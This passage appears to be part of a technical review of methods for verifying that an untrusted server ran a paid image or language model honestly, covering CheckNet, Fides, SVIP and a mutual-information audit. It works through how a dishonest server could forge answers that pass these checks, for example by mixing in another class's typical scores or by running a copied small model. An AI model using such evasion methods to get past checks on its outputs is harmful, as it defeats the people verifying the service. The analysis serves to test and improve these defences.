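If the sets did not overlap, the server could read the arrangement almost directly from the weights. Each set would be a separate classifier trained on the same photographs and the same values from the layer below. If the owner trains every set with the softmax loss and a small penalty on large weights, all the sets have the same best solution. The 30 cat nodes would then have nearly identical weights, and so would the 30 dog nodes. The server could raise all 30 dog nodes together without knowing which cat node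 goes with which dog node.

Dietterich and Bakiri explain in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* why redundant outputs should not be copies of one another. They gave each of ten handwritten digits a 15-bit code and trained a separate function for each bit. Any two codes differ in at least seven positions, so the system can correct up to three wrong bits. This works only if the errors in different bits are largely uncorrelated, so they chose codes that gave each function a different classification task. All CrossCheck sets perform the same task. When the server is honest, the sets therefore tend to agree and false alarms stay rare. But a dishonest server can use one piece of knowledge about dogs to change many sets at once, which breaks the independence assumed in the binomial formula.

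Trained classifiers also produce very regular output. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured three types of network on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10. As training continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, the values in the layer before the output moved towards a single average for each class, and the weights of each output node lined up with the average for its class. CrossCheck does not change that layer. If the original network had reached this state, all training photographs of dogs would produce nearly the same 100 scores, while the scores for new photographs would vary more.

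An attack on split learning gives some idea of how few examples a server would need. In split learning, two parties each run some of a network's layers, and one of them keeps the class labels private. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, grouped the values at the last layer by their distance from one another, using just one labelled example per class. On CIFAR-10, this recovered the class of 99.7% of the training images and 72.3% of the test images, although the network classified only 79% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it recovered 81.4% and 26.0% respectively, and the network was 50% accurate. Liu and Lyu did not try to recover secret groups of output nodes, but a CheckNet server does not have to either, since it can return the scores that another class normally produces.

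### Forgeries that resemble a replay

Comiter and colleagues discuss a server that tries to learn the sets, but they did not test one. They argue that its forgery would "resemble a replay attack", because the server would be imitating another class's output, and that HashCheck would then have to catch it.

A replayed vector passes CrossCheck because an honest run produced it, so its votes agree. If the server returns yesterday's dog vector for today's cat photograph, every set that classified the dog correctly votes dog again. CrossCheck doesn't examine the photograph, so changing the number of sets won't help, and any threshold strict enough to reject the replay would also reject honest answers.

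The argument holds for a server that copies another class's vector completely, but a server can copy it only partly. Suppose the ten-node network typically gives the dog vector below, and the server mixes 45% of the honest cat vector with 55% of the dog vector.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cat | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
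| Typical dog | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Sets A, B and D now vote dog and C votes cat, so the mixture passes with three votes. The mixture lies 25° from the honest vector, and the dog vector lies 45° away. In a 64-bit code, the mixture would change about 9 bits on average and the dog vector about 16, so HashCheck is more likely to accept the mixture than a full replay. The server could make the mixture without knowing the sets, because it needed only a photograph of a dog.

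For a photograph whose two leading classes are nearly tied, a much smaller share of the dog vector would be enough. CrossCheck was meant to cover this case for HashCheck. It does so if the server changes scores blindly, but it probably fails if the server has first run the network on its own pictures for a few minutes. The verifier could look for suspiciously narrow winning margins within the sets. The mixture has these, but so do honest answers for ambiguous photographs.

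### How much the sets should overlap

With 30 sets of 10 nodes drawn from only 100 nodes, each node belongs to three sets on average. According to Comiter and colleagues, this overlap makes it harder for a server to work out which nodes belong together. A node that stands for cat in one set and dog in another produces a higher output for both animals, and the near-identical groups of weights disappear.

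Overlap also makes the sets conflict. Suppose that node 20 stands for cat in one set and dog in another, while node 31 stands for dog in the first set and cat in the second. For a photograph of a cat, the first set votes correctly only if node 20 scores higher than node 31, and the second only if node 31 scores higher. Training cannot satisfy both conditions, so one of the two sets will give the wrong vote.

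How often this happens depends on the number of sets and nodes. Two sets contradict each other on cats if each contains the other's cat node in a different role. For two random sets of 10 among 100 nodes, the probability is 9/100 × 9/99, or 0.8%. Thirty sets form 435 pairs, so each class has between three and four contradictory pairs on average. Chains of three or more sets can also contradict one another. An honest answer will therefore often get fewer than 30 votes, so the owner must set T_c low enough to allow for that.

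| Output nodes | Sets | Average number of sets per node | Contradictory pairs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 |

This fits what Comiter and colleagues found: CheckNet detected targeted manipulation better with more output nodes or fewer sets. They suggest that an owner may accept somewhat worse detection in return for better concealment. That trade-off is doubtful if the server can forge an answer without finding the sets, as the mixture shows. Adding nodes is better than using fewer sets because it reduces the conflicts without reducing the number of votes, although it lengthens every answer.

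Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Split Unlearning*, describe a privacy method for split learning that similarly replaces each label with several masked labels in shuffled order, so that the server learns neither how many classes there are nor what they mean. They also add random noise to the values that accompany each masked label, and use the amount of noise to derive a limit on how well the server can tell whether two masked labels stand for the same class. In CrossCheck the server calculates the scores itself, so the owner cannot add noise that the server cannot see. Yu, Jiang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the exact number of classes can infer more, and this number is hard to keep secret from anyone who can look at the photographs.

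### Replacing the sets

In SVIP, the check for language models, the user replaces the secret every few hundred prompts, and the server receives only an encoded form of each secret. Sun and colleagues tested a server that poses as a user, collects pairs of secrets and their encoded forms, and trains a network to reverse the encoding. With 10,000 pairs, the network recovered no new secrets. With 200,000 pairs it recovered 12% to 40% of them, depending on the language model, and with a million pairs 60% to 92%. They recommend retraining the whole check after 200,000 secrets, which takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor. Anchuri and colleagues count this reliance on fresh secrets as a drawback of SVIP.

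The CheckNet paper gives no such schedule. An owner could draw new sets, retrain the last layer and send it to the server. The owner would also have to retrain HashCheck's f, as after any other model update. New sets would make the server's old dog vectors useless, but the server could replace them the same day by running its dog photographs through the network with the new last layer.

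## Measured detection rates and costs of the two CheckNet checks

Comiter and colleagues tested HashCheck and CrossCheck together in 2019, against replayed, random and altered answers.

### The experiment

The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and measured 32 by 32 pixels. The classifiers were AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and MobileNet, a 2017 design for phones and other small devices. Both had 100 output nodes and 30 CrossCheck sets, and the bithashes had 64 bits.

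The simulated attacks were simple versions of the three types. Random answers had scores drawn separately for each node to resemble honest ones, replayed answers were valid vectors from other photographs, and altered answers were honest vectors with n scores raised above the highest one. Comiter and colleagues do not give the value of n.

An answer had to pass every check to be accepted. To plot detection rates against false alarm rates, the researchers tried seven evenly spaced values of each threshold, for 49 pairs in total. T_c, the number of votes CrossCheck requires, ran from 0 to 30, and T_h, the number of differing bits HashCheck allows, ran from 0 to 64. They dropped every pair that gave a strictly worse trade-off than another.

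This grid is coarse, with no values of T_h between 21 and 32. A code of random bits passes 0.4% of the time at 21 and 55% of the time at 32, so a good compromise may well lie between them. Drawing straight lines across such gaps usually makes the AUC too low.

Choosing the best pairs after seeing the results makes the measured detection rate too high. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn against setting thresholds on the test data and recommend a separate validation set. The CheckNet paper mentions only a training set and a test set. With 49 candidates and 10,000 test photographs, the effect is probably small.

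Each attack has its own curve, but an owner must choose one pair of thresholds without knowing which attack will come. CrossCheck rejects replays no more often than honest answers, so the best T_c against replays should be close to 0. Detecting altered answers requires a much stricter T_c. The owner therefore cannot expect the best detection rate on all three curves at once.

### Detection of each attack

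| Attack | AUC on MobileNet | AUC on AlexNet | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random output | 0.98 | 0.99 | HashCheck and CrossCheck |
| Targeted manipulation | 0.95 | 0.97 | Mainly CrossCheck |
| Replay | 0.88 | 0.87 | HashCheck only |

Replays are the hardest to detect because only HashCheck can expose them, and its success depends on how well the small network f predicts the code.

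Some of the replays were probably undetectable. If Comiter and colleagues picked the other photograph at random, it showed the same class one time in ten. If HashCheck could not distinguish those replays from honest answers at all (an AUC of 0.5) but separated all the others perfectly, its overall AUC would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. With the same AUC of 0.5 for same-class replays, the measured overall AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 correspond to about 0.92 and 0.91 for replays from a different class. So f's mistakes account for more of the shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1 than same-class replays do.

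The random attack was easy to detect. In an honest run, the scores of the nodes that stand for cat rise together, but a server that draws each score separately loses this pattern, so the votes scatter. If the votes spread evenly over ten classes, fewer than one made-up vector in 200 gets past a threshold of 10 votes. The AUC falls 0.01 or 0.02 short of 1, probably because some honest answers get few votes when their sets contradict one another or the photograph is ambiguous.

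The result for targeted manipulation depends heavily on the unknown n. Raising one node out of 100 affects about three of the 30 sets, which is hard to detect but does not change the class. Raising seven random nodes affects about 16 sets. The votes of those sets scatter, so the correct class still wins with about 16 votes, but a strict threshold would reject the answer because that total is too low. Such attacks are easy to detect and usually fail to change the class, so a test that includes many of them is weak evidence that the check would catch a server that can choose its nodes well.

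### Code length, sets and nodes

Comiter and colleagues also varied the settings for targeted manipulation on AlexNet. Detection improved with longer codes. It also improved with more output nodes and fewer sets, both of which reduce conflicts between sets.

Longer codes help because they measure the angle between two output vectors more precisely. For vectors 60° apart, the standard error of the estimated angle is 15° with 32 bits and 11° with 64. The error halves each time the number of bits quadruples, so the gain soon becomes small. Extra bits cannot correct f when it predicts the wrong class, since most of them will also belong to that class.

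### Accuracy of the altered answers that pass

An altered answer that escapes detection may do no harm, because the majority of the sets can still vote for the correct class. Comiter and colleagues therefore measured *effective accuracy*, the accuracy on attacked answers that the checks did not reject. Suppose that a server alters 1,000 answers and the checks reject 900. If the vote gives the correct class for 85 of the remaining 100, the effective accuracy is 85%, and the server has succeeded in 15 of its 1,000 attempts. (These numbers are invented.)

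The measurement used AlexNet with 32-bit codes, T_h values of 5, 8 and 16, and T_c values from 0 to 8. The network probably had 10 sets and 100 output nodes. The paper's caption gives 10 classes and 100 sets, but it probably mixes up the symbols, because a threshold of at most 8 votes makes little sense with 100 sets.

The checks rejected most of the altered answers, and the network's accuracy on those that passed was about the same as the original network's accuracy on photographs without an attack. Effective accuracy fell with looser thresholds. At T_h = 16, for example, HashCheck does very little, since even a random 32-bit code passes 57% of the time.

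Effective accuracy can be high even if a check rejects nothing, because an attack that raises only one or two random nodes leaves the class correct in almost every altered answer. The measure also leaves out rejected answers, so it doesn't reflect the loss to a customer who has 900 answers out of 1,000 rejected and is left without a usable service. Against a server that mixes in another class's typical vector, effective accuracy would be close to zero, because a mixture that passes the check usually gives the class the server wanted.

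### Computation and communication

For AlexNet with ten classes, HashCheck needed about 1% as many multiply-accumulate operations as the inference itself. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, and counting them is the usual way to measure a network's computation. Comiter and colleagues give formulas for how the computation grows with the number of pairs of functions f and g (N_h), the code length (l), the number of output nodes (N_o), the number of classes (N_c) and the number of nodes in the layer before the output (p). The AlexNet example uses one pair of functions and p = 4,096, as in the original AlexNet.

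| Cost | Without CheckNet | With CheckNet | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for HashCheck | None | N_h × l × N_o | 6,400 |
| Operations in the last layer | N_c × p | N_o × p | 40,960 becomes 409,600 |
| Scores returned | N_c | N_o | 10 becomes 100 |

The HashCheck formula counts only the operations in g, which is the smaller part of the work. It leaves out f, whose computation depends on the number of pixels and the width of its hidden layer. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so an f with 500 hidden nodes would need about 1.6 million operations, about 245 times as many as g. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, an f with as many hidden nodes would need about 75 million. The large network's computation also grows with the size of the photograph, so f's computation need not grow relative to it.

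The paper gives HashCheck's additional communication as 2.9 kB, which is hard to explain. The verifier runs f and g itself, and a 64-bit code would occupy only 8 bytes even if someone had to send it. CrossCheck adds 90 scores to the answer, which take 2,880 bits at 32 bits each. The figure may therefore belong to CrossCheck and be in kilobits, which would make it about 360 bytes.

The amount of data returned grows with the number of classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes and the same tenfold expansion would return 10,000 scores, or about 40 kB, per photograph. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments would have to return a million scores, or about 4 MB, for every fragment it generates.

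### From AUC to detection rates

An owner needs to know the detection rate at a false alarm rate it can live with. Comiter and colleagues print curves but do not list such pairs of rates. A common simplification gives a rough idea. It assumes that the suspicion scores of honest and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

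where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average honest score. The table applies these formulas to the MobileNet results. Its detection rates are estimates, not measurements.

| Attack | AUC | Detection at 20% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output | 0.98 | 98% | 90% | 72% |
| Targeted manipulation | 0.95 | 93% | 75% | 50% |
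| Replay | 0.88 | 79% | 51% | 25% |

The true rates could be quite different. A check with only one useful setting, at which it detects 99.5% of false answers and rejects 3.5% of honest ones, also has an AUC of 0.98. The bell curves would give it a detection rate of 86% at the same false alarm rate. For this reason, Arp and colleagues recommend examining the curve only up to a tolerable false alarm rate and computing the area under that part.

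### When false answers are rare

In the first section's example, with 90% detection, 5% false alarms and 1% false answers, about 15% of the rejections were correct. With 80% detection and 20% false alarms, which are invented rates close to the estimate for replays on MobileNet, only 3.9% are correct. Out of 10,000 answers, the check rejects 80 of the 100 false ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest ones.

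In general, if q is the share of false answers, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

share of rejected answers that are false = qd / [qd + (1 − q)a]

When q is small, the false alarm rate dominates this expression. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives a network security example in which a small installation produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches all 20 records needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects that staff would stop responding to them.

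The false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.8% for half of the verifier's rejections to be correct at 80% detection. Tightening one check does not achieve this, because a stricter alarm threshold also lowers the detection rate. By the bell-curve estimate for replays, a threshold strict enough to make half of the rejections correct would detect only about 5% of replays.

The check can still be useful if a rejection leads to a second run of the model instead of an accusation. In the invented example, the verifier would rerun 20.6% of the photographs and find 80% of the false answers, whereas rerunning the same number at random would find only 20.6% of them. The share of false answers among those it accepts would fall from 1% to 0.25%. However, checking would then take more than 20% of the computation of the inference instead of 1%, and the verifier would need a trusted machine that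 can run the large model.

### Judging a server over many answers

A verifier can also ignore individual rejections and count them. At the same invented setting, an honest server has 20% of its answers rejected. A server that falsifies a share q of its answers has a rejection rate of

r = 0.2 + 0.6q

The verifier accuses the server if the count exceeds a cut-off. If it wants to accuse an honest server at most 5% of the time and miss a dishonest one at most 5% of the time, the number of answers it needs is approximately

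n = [1.645 × (√(0.2 × 0.8) + √(r(1 − r))) / (r − 0.2)]²

The first row below comes from the exact binomial distribution, because the approximation is poor for so few answers.

| Share of answers that are false | Rejection rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 7 |
| 50% | 50% | About 25 |
| 10% | 26% | About 530 |
| 1% | 20.6% | About 49,000 |

CheckNet is most convincing against a lazy server that never runs the model, which it detects within a few answers even though the check wrongly flags one honest answer in five. A server that cheats on 1% of its answers takes a very long time to detect, but it saves only 1% of its computation. The method does not protect against an adversarial server that needs just one false answer.

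The last row also assumes that the verifier knows the honest rejection rate almost exactly. If the camera moves to a darker room and the honest rate rises from 20% to 21%, that change is larger than the effect of the cheating. After counting rejections over 49,000 answers, the verifier would then almost certainly accuse an honest server. The verifier also needs more answers than the formula gives if rejections come in runs, for example when a camera sends many similar photographs that f gets wrong.

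### Untested conditions and later work

Comiter and colleagues did not test an adaptive server. They argue that its forgeries would resemble replays, but even if so, the relevant AUC would be 0.87 or 0.88, not the 0.95 or 0.97 measured for blind manipulation. Arp and colleagues consider it mandatory for security research to test a defence against an attacker who specifically targets it. They reviewed 30 papers that use machine learning, all from leading security conferences, and found the description of the attacker at least partly inadequate in more than half.

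The source of the test attacks can also change the measured detection rate. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious phone apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It found 96% of the malicious apps. The rate fell to 85% when both kinds came from Google's store, partly because the first version had learned to recognise the store. CheckNet's figures similarly cover only its three simulated attacks, and a server that made up its scores more carefully could evade detection more often.

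The experiment included no large photographs or large models. Comiter and colleagues report similar trends on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-100, but they omit the results for lack of space. The CIFAR-100 result would have been informative because, with 100 classes, each CrossCheck set needs 100 nodes. In a network with 100 output nodes, every set would use all of them, so the network must have had either a larger last layer or sets that overlapped completely. Comiter and colleagues also describe the loss of accuracy from retraining the last layer as negligible, but they give no figure.

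There is no known replication or later test of CheckNet. The 2019 version is marked "Preprint. Under review", and later work on the same problem has mostly used other systems for comparison. Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues (2023), in *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation...*, tested their system Fides against altered answers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet collection. They compared its speed with that of Slalom and Chiron, which both rely on trusted execution environments, but did not include CheckNet.

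## Comparing the answer with a smaller model and with intermediate outputs

HashCheck's f is a very small predictor, and its mistakes limit what the check can detect. Fides, a system by Kumar and colleagues, uses a complete classifier instead. The large network that the customer pays for is the *service model*, and a smaller network for the same task is the *verification model*. Both classify the same photograph. A third network, the *detector*, takes their two lists of probabilities and estimates whether the server altered the service model's list.

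### A small model trained to imitate the large one

The owner produces the verification model by *distillation*, training a small "student" network to reproduce both the correct labels and the probabilities output by a large "teacher" network. The probabilities contain more information than the labels. For example, if the teacher's output for a cat photograph is 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse, it rates the photograph as more like a dog than a horse.

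In Fides, the student is a network already trained on other images. The owner retrains its last layer, and the layer before it if the accuracy is too low, until the student reaches a chosen fraction of the teacher's accuracy. Training relies mostly on the teacher's probabilities at first and mostly on the true labels later. Finally, the owner stores the student's weights as 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space.

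| Service and verification model | Millions of weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 | 60.4 and 25.6 | 93.8% and 93.4% | 77.0% and 77.3% | 73.0% and 70.7% |
| DenseNet-201 and DenseNet-121 | 20.2 and 8.1 | 94.9% and 95.3% | 78.7% and 76.1% | 73.3% and 69.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 and EfficientNet-B0 | 66.7 and 5.3 | 96.7% and 96.9% | 83.8% and 83.4% | 79.7% and 72.2% |

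For a check, agreement between the two models matters more than accuracy, and similar accuracies do not guarantee agreement. The two ResNets could disagree on as few as 2.4% of ImageNet photographs, or on 56% if they never made a mistake on the same one. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often predict quite differently from their teachers, even when the students are large enough to match them perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100%, in tests that mainly used students of the same design as the teacher. Fides probably adds to the disagreement by emphasising true labels late in training, because this trains the student to be right where the teacher is wrong.

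### Jeffreys divergence

The usual measure of how far one list of probabilities P lies from another list Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

It changes if P and Q trade places. *Jeffreys divergence*, as Kumar and colleagues define it, is the average of the two directions:

J = ½ D(P‖Q) + ½ D(Q‖P) = ½ [(p₁ − q₁) ln(p₁/q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) ln(p₂/q₂) + …]

Suppose the small model gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The honest answer was 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so J = ½ (0.0024 + 0.0099 + 0.0014) = 0.007. If the server swaps the first two numbers in its answer, J = ½ (1.337 + 1.199 + 0.001) = 1.27. The table adds a subtler forgery and a second photograph, for which the two models' answers differ even when the server is honest.

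| Photograph and answer | Server's probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Small model's probabilities | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, honest | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Clear cat, swapped | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Clear cat, dog wins by a hair | 0.479, 0.479, 0.042 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Unclear cat, honest | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.20 |
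| Unclear cat, swapped | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.006 |

Jeffreys divergence (J) has no upper limit, as *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) shows, so the Fides paper is wrong to call it "bounded" and normalised. The highest average J in the Fides tests is 14.08. If a server rounds a tiny probability to zero, J becomes infinite and an honest answer looks forged. A verifier can prevent this by setting a minimum probability or by using the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always bounded (*On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, 2019).

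### An attack can raise or lower the divergence

In the example, the swap raises J for the clear photograph and lowers it for the unclear one. Kumar and colleagues found both patterns on all three datasets and for all three types of network. These are their average values for the ResNet pair:

| Dataset | Models agreed: honest answer | Models agreed: after attack | Models disagreed: honest answer | Models disagreed: after attack |
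|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 13.09 | 4.76 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 9.53 | 4.77 | 3.67 |
| ImageNet | 0.035 | 3.96 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

An attack is easy to detect if the two models agreed before it. If they disagreed, the server's answer was already far from the small model's, and changing it tends to bring it closer. The client does not know whether the models agreed before the attack. On ImageNet, J averages 1.30 with a spread of 0.56 for honest disagreements and 1.07 with a spread of 0.58 for attacked ones, so the two groups overlap almost completely. Fides uses a trained detector because no single threshold on J can separate honest answers from false ones.

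### Training the detector against a forger

The detector is a small network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 nodes. Training it only on known attacks could leave it unable to recognise new ones, so the owner also trains a *generator* that invents false answers. The generator starts as a copy of the service model with four extra layers. It produces a list of probabilities for each photograph, and its training rewards it for giving a class that differs from the true label and for getting the detector to accept the answer. The detector learns to tell the generator's answers from honest ones, so each has to improve as the other does.

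The owner trains another small network alongside them to restore the true class after an attack. It chooses among five cases:

1. Both models were right.
2. Only the service model was right.
3. Only the verification model was right.
4. Both were wrong, with different classes.
5. Both were wrong, with the same class.

In cases 1 and 3 the client can take the verification model's class. Case 2 is harder, because the server has overwritten the only correct answer. The true class may still have the second-highest probability in the altered list, but a careful server can remove it. In cases 4 and 5 neither model predicted the right class.

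### Results for Fides

Kumar and colleagues tested about 9,000 photographs from each dataset, with honest answers and four kinds of attack. In the *naive* attack, the server changes the probabilities arbitrarily. In the *advanced* attack, the server knows how the check works. It may average the two highest probabilities and then put the wrong class slightly ahead, as in the third row of the worked example. It may instead train its own verification model and use it to find a less conspicuous forgery. In the other two attacks, the server doesn't edit the probabilities directly. One alters the photograph's pixels slightly so that the large network misclassifies it (FGSM and PGD are two methods for this). The other plants a *backdoor*, which makes the network misclassify photographs that contain a certain pattern.

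The first four columns of figures give the detector's accuracy, the share of all test answers, honest and false, that it judged correctly.

| Dataset and network | Naive | Advanced | FGSM/PGD | Backdoor | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 95.1% | 95.3% | 89.3% | 95.2% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 96.2% | 96.4% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 97.4% | 97.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 5% |
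| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 91.6% | 86.6% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 89.9% | 82.2% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet | 92.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 84.4% | 78.9% | 87.9% | 89.4% | 20% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 82.4% | 76.1% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 23% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 83.6% | 76.4% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 23% |

The best result is 97.6%, which the paper's abstract rounds to "up to 98%". The reported average is 91%. The paper's text puts accuracy on ImageNet above 87%, but the twelve ImageNet figures average 84%.

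The last column is a reconstruction, because the paper does not list false alarm rates. It does give each accuracy A together with an F1 score F, another summary of the same errors. If the test contained equal numbers of honest and false answers, and the F1 score treats honest answers as the positives, then

share of honest answers accepted = F(1 − A) / (1 − F)

For the advanced attack on ResNet with ImageNet, A = 0.7887 and F = 0.7905. The detector therefore accepted 80% of honest answers and caught 78% of false ones. The assumptions seem to be right, since different attacks on the same network give almost the same false alarm rate, as they should if the honest answers were the same. (Two of the 36 F1 scores do not fit and are probably misprints.)

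Fides detects nearly every switched answer on CIFAR-10, but it also rejects 5% to 9% of honest ones. On ImageNet, it detects about three quarters of the advanced forgeries and rejects more than a fifth of honest answers. If 1% of ImageNet answers were false, fewer than 4% of its rejections would be correct.

On answers that the detector had rejected, the restoring network was correct 80% of the time on average and 94% at best. The verification models' accuracy averages 82% over the nine combinations. The comparison is rough because the two averages were not measured on the same photographs, but it suggests that a client would do about as well by using the small model's class instead.

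None of the four attacks is a pure replay. A replayed vector from the wrong class should resemble a naive switch and be about as easy to catch. One from the right class usually has a low divergence, like an honest answer, so Fides is likely to miss it, as HashCheck is.

### Running the small model without a trusted execution environment

Fides as published depends on specialised hardware because its verification model runs inside a trusted execution environment on the untrusted server. The client receives the answers from both the verification model and the main model. The client's device runs only the detector and the restoring network, which took less than 260 microseconds in the worst case on three consumer processors.

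The protected run is also the main source of overhead. It was 1.7 to 25.7 times as fast as Chiron, which runs the whole large model in protected memory, and 4.8 to 26.4 times as fast as the matrix checks of another system, Slalom. Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the advantage over Slalom to the fact that they ran its checks one after another. For DenseNet, the protected run of the small model took 0.18 seconds longer than an unprotected run of the large one on the same processor.

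A verifier could avoid this hardware by running the small model on its own device. The server could not then interfere with the model, and the verifier would not have to trust a processor's manufacturer. With 8-bit weights, the models would occupy about 5 MB for EfficientNet-B0, 8 MB for DenseNet-121 and 26 MB for ResNet-50, which a phone can easily hold. Computation is a bigger problem than storage. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications and ResNet-152 about 11 billion, so checking ResNet-152 with ResNet-50 takes roughly a third of the work that the verifier wanted to outsource. EfficientNet-B0 needs about 0.4 billion. By comparison, HashCheck added about 1% for AlexNet.

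On CIFAR-10, the small models are as accurate as the large ones, so a verifier who has a small model would have little reason to outsource. Outsourcing makes more sense on ImageNet, where the large EfficientNet is 7.6 percentage points more accurate than the small one, but the detector also performs worst there.

An owner can keep the small model private, but a customer would have to get it from the provider, who may not want to give away a network nearly as good as the one it sells. If the provider does share it, a dishonest server operator can pose as a customer and get a copy. The operator could then run only the small model and return its probabilities, perhaps with a little noise. The divergence would be close to zero for every photograph, so the detector would probably accept all the answers. To return wrong classes, the operator could calculate in advance which photographs the two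 models disagree on, and switch those answers to the small model's class.

Customers can check answers more easily when the model's weights are public. Miao and Fang (2025) built a check that users of language models can run themselves, described in *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services*. It uses the scores a model assigns to possible next words to recognise text from a degraded model. They ran the check on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 3080 Ti, by keeping parts of the model outside the card's memory.

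### What intermediate outputs add

A final answer often reveals little about which model produced it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the text of a language model with 13 billion weights from that of six smaller models. It rejected 36% of the larger model's texts and accepted 59% of the smaller models' texts. Their system, SVIP, therefore uses values from inside the model. The audit by Zhu and colleagues also uses such values and works on a whole batch of answers at once.

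The audit measures *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For an input X and a layer's output T,

I(X;T) = h(X) + h(T) − h(X,T)

where h is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose X is one of four equally likely photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, and T shows only whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Then h(X) = 2 bits, h(T) = 1 and h(X,T) = 2, so I(X;T) = 1 bit. Each layer of a network discards some information about the photograph and keeps the rest. How much it keeps depends on the network's design and training, so a series of these values can serve as a fingerprint of the model.

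### How the audit works

Before the service opens, the auditor collects photographs and keeps their labels to itself. The provider saves a copy of the network after every round of training and runs each copy on these photographs. It adds slight random noise after each layer, because mutual information is otherwise ill-defined for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. It compresses each selected layer's output to a short list of numbers, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and sends the lists to the auditor. The auditor estimates the mutual information for each copy and trains a small regression network to predict accuracy from these values.

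Later, a customer uses the service and sends the auditor its compressed photographs and the answers. The auditor obtains the compressed layer outputs from the provider, estimates the mutual information again and predicts the accuracy. Among the saved copies, it picks the one whose recorded accuracy is closest to this prediction. It then compares nine values with those of that copy: I(X;T) for each of five layers, and the mutual information between each of the four neighbouring pairs of layers. If d is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of nine values, then

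- confidence = 1 if d is at most 0.3
- confidence = 1 − (d − 0.3)/1.7 if d is between 0.3 and 2.0
- confidence = 0 if d is more than 2.0.

The accuracy estimates explained 92% to 99% of the variation in the true accuracy of partly trained networks, depending on the network and dataset. The evidence for a link between mutual information and accuracy is experimental, because the proof that accuracy is nearly a function of mutual information assumes that the two stay close.

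### Tests against adaptive servers

Zhu and colleagues simulated three dishonest providers. The first skips the model and adds noise to the compressed photographs, adjusting the noise until each I(X;T) has the expected value, then presents the result as layer outputs (*input masking*). The second uses a network of the right design trained on other data, and the third uses a simpler network trained on the right data. The table shows the distances d calculated from the published mutual-information values.

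| Network and data | Honest | Input masking | Other training data | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.84 | 2.99 | 2.14 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 2.59 | 8.97 | 3.12 |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| Transformer, news articles | 0.01 | 10.40 | 18.37 | 3.18 |

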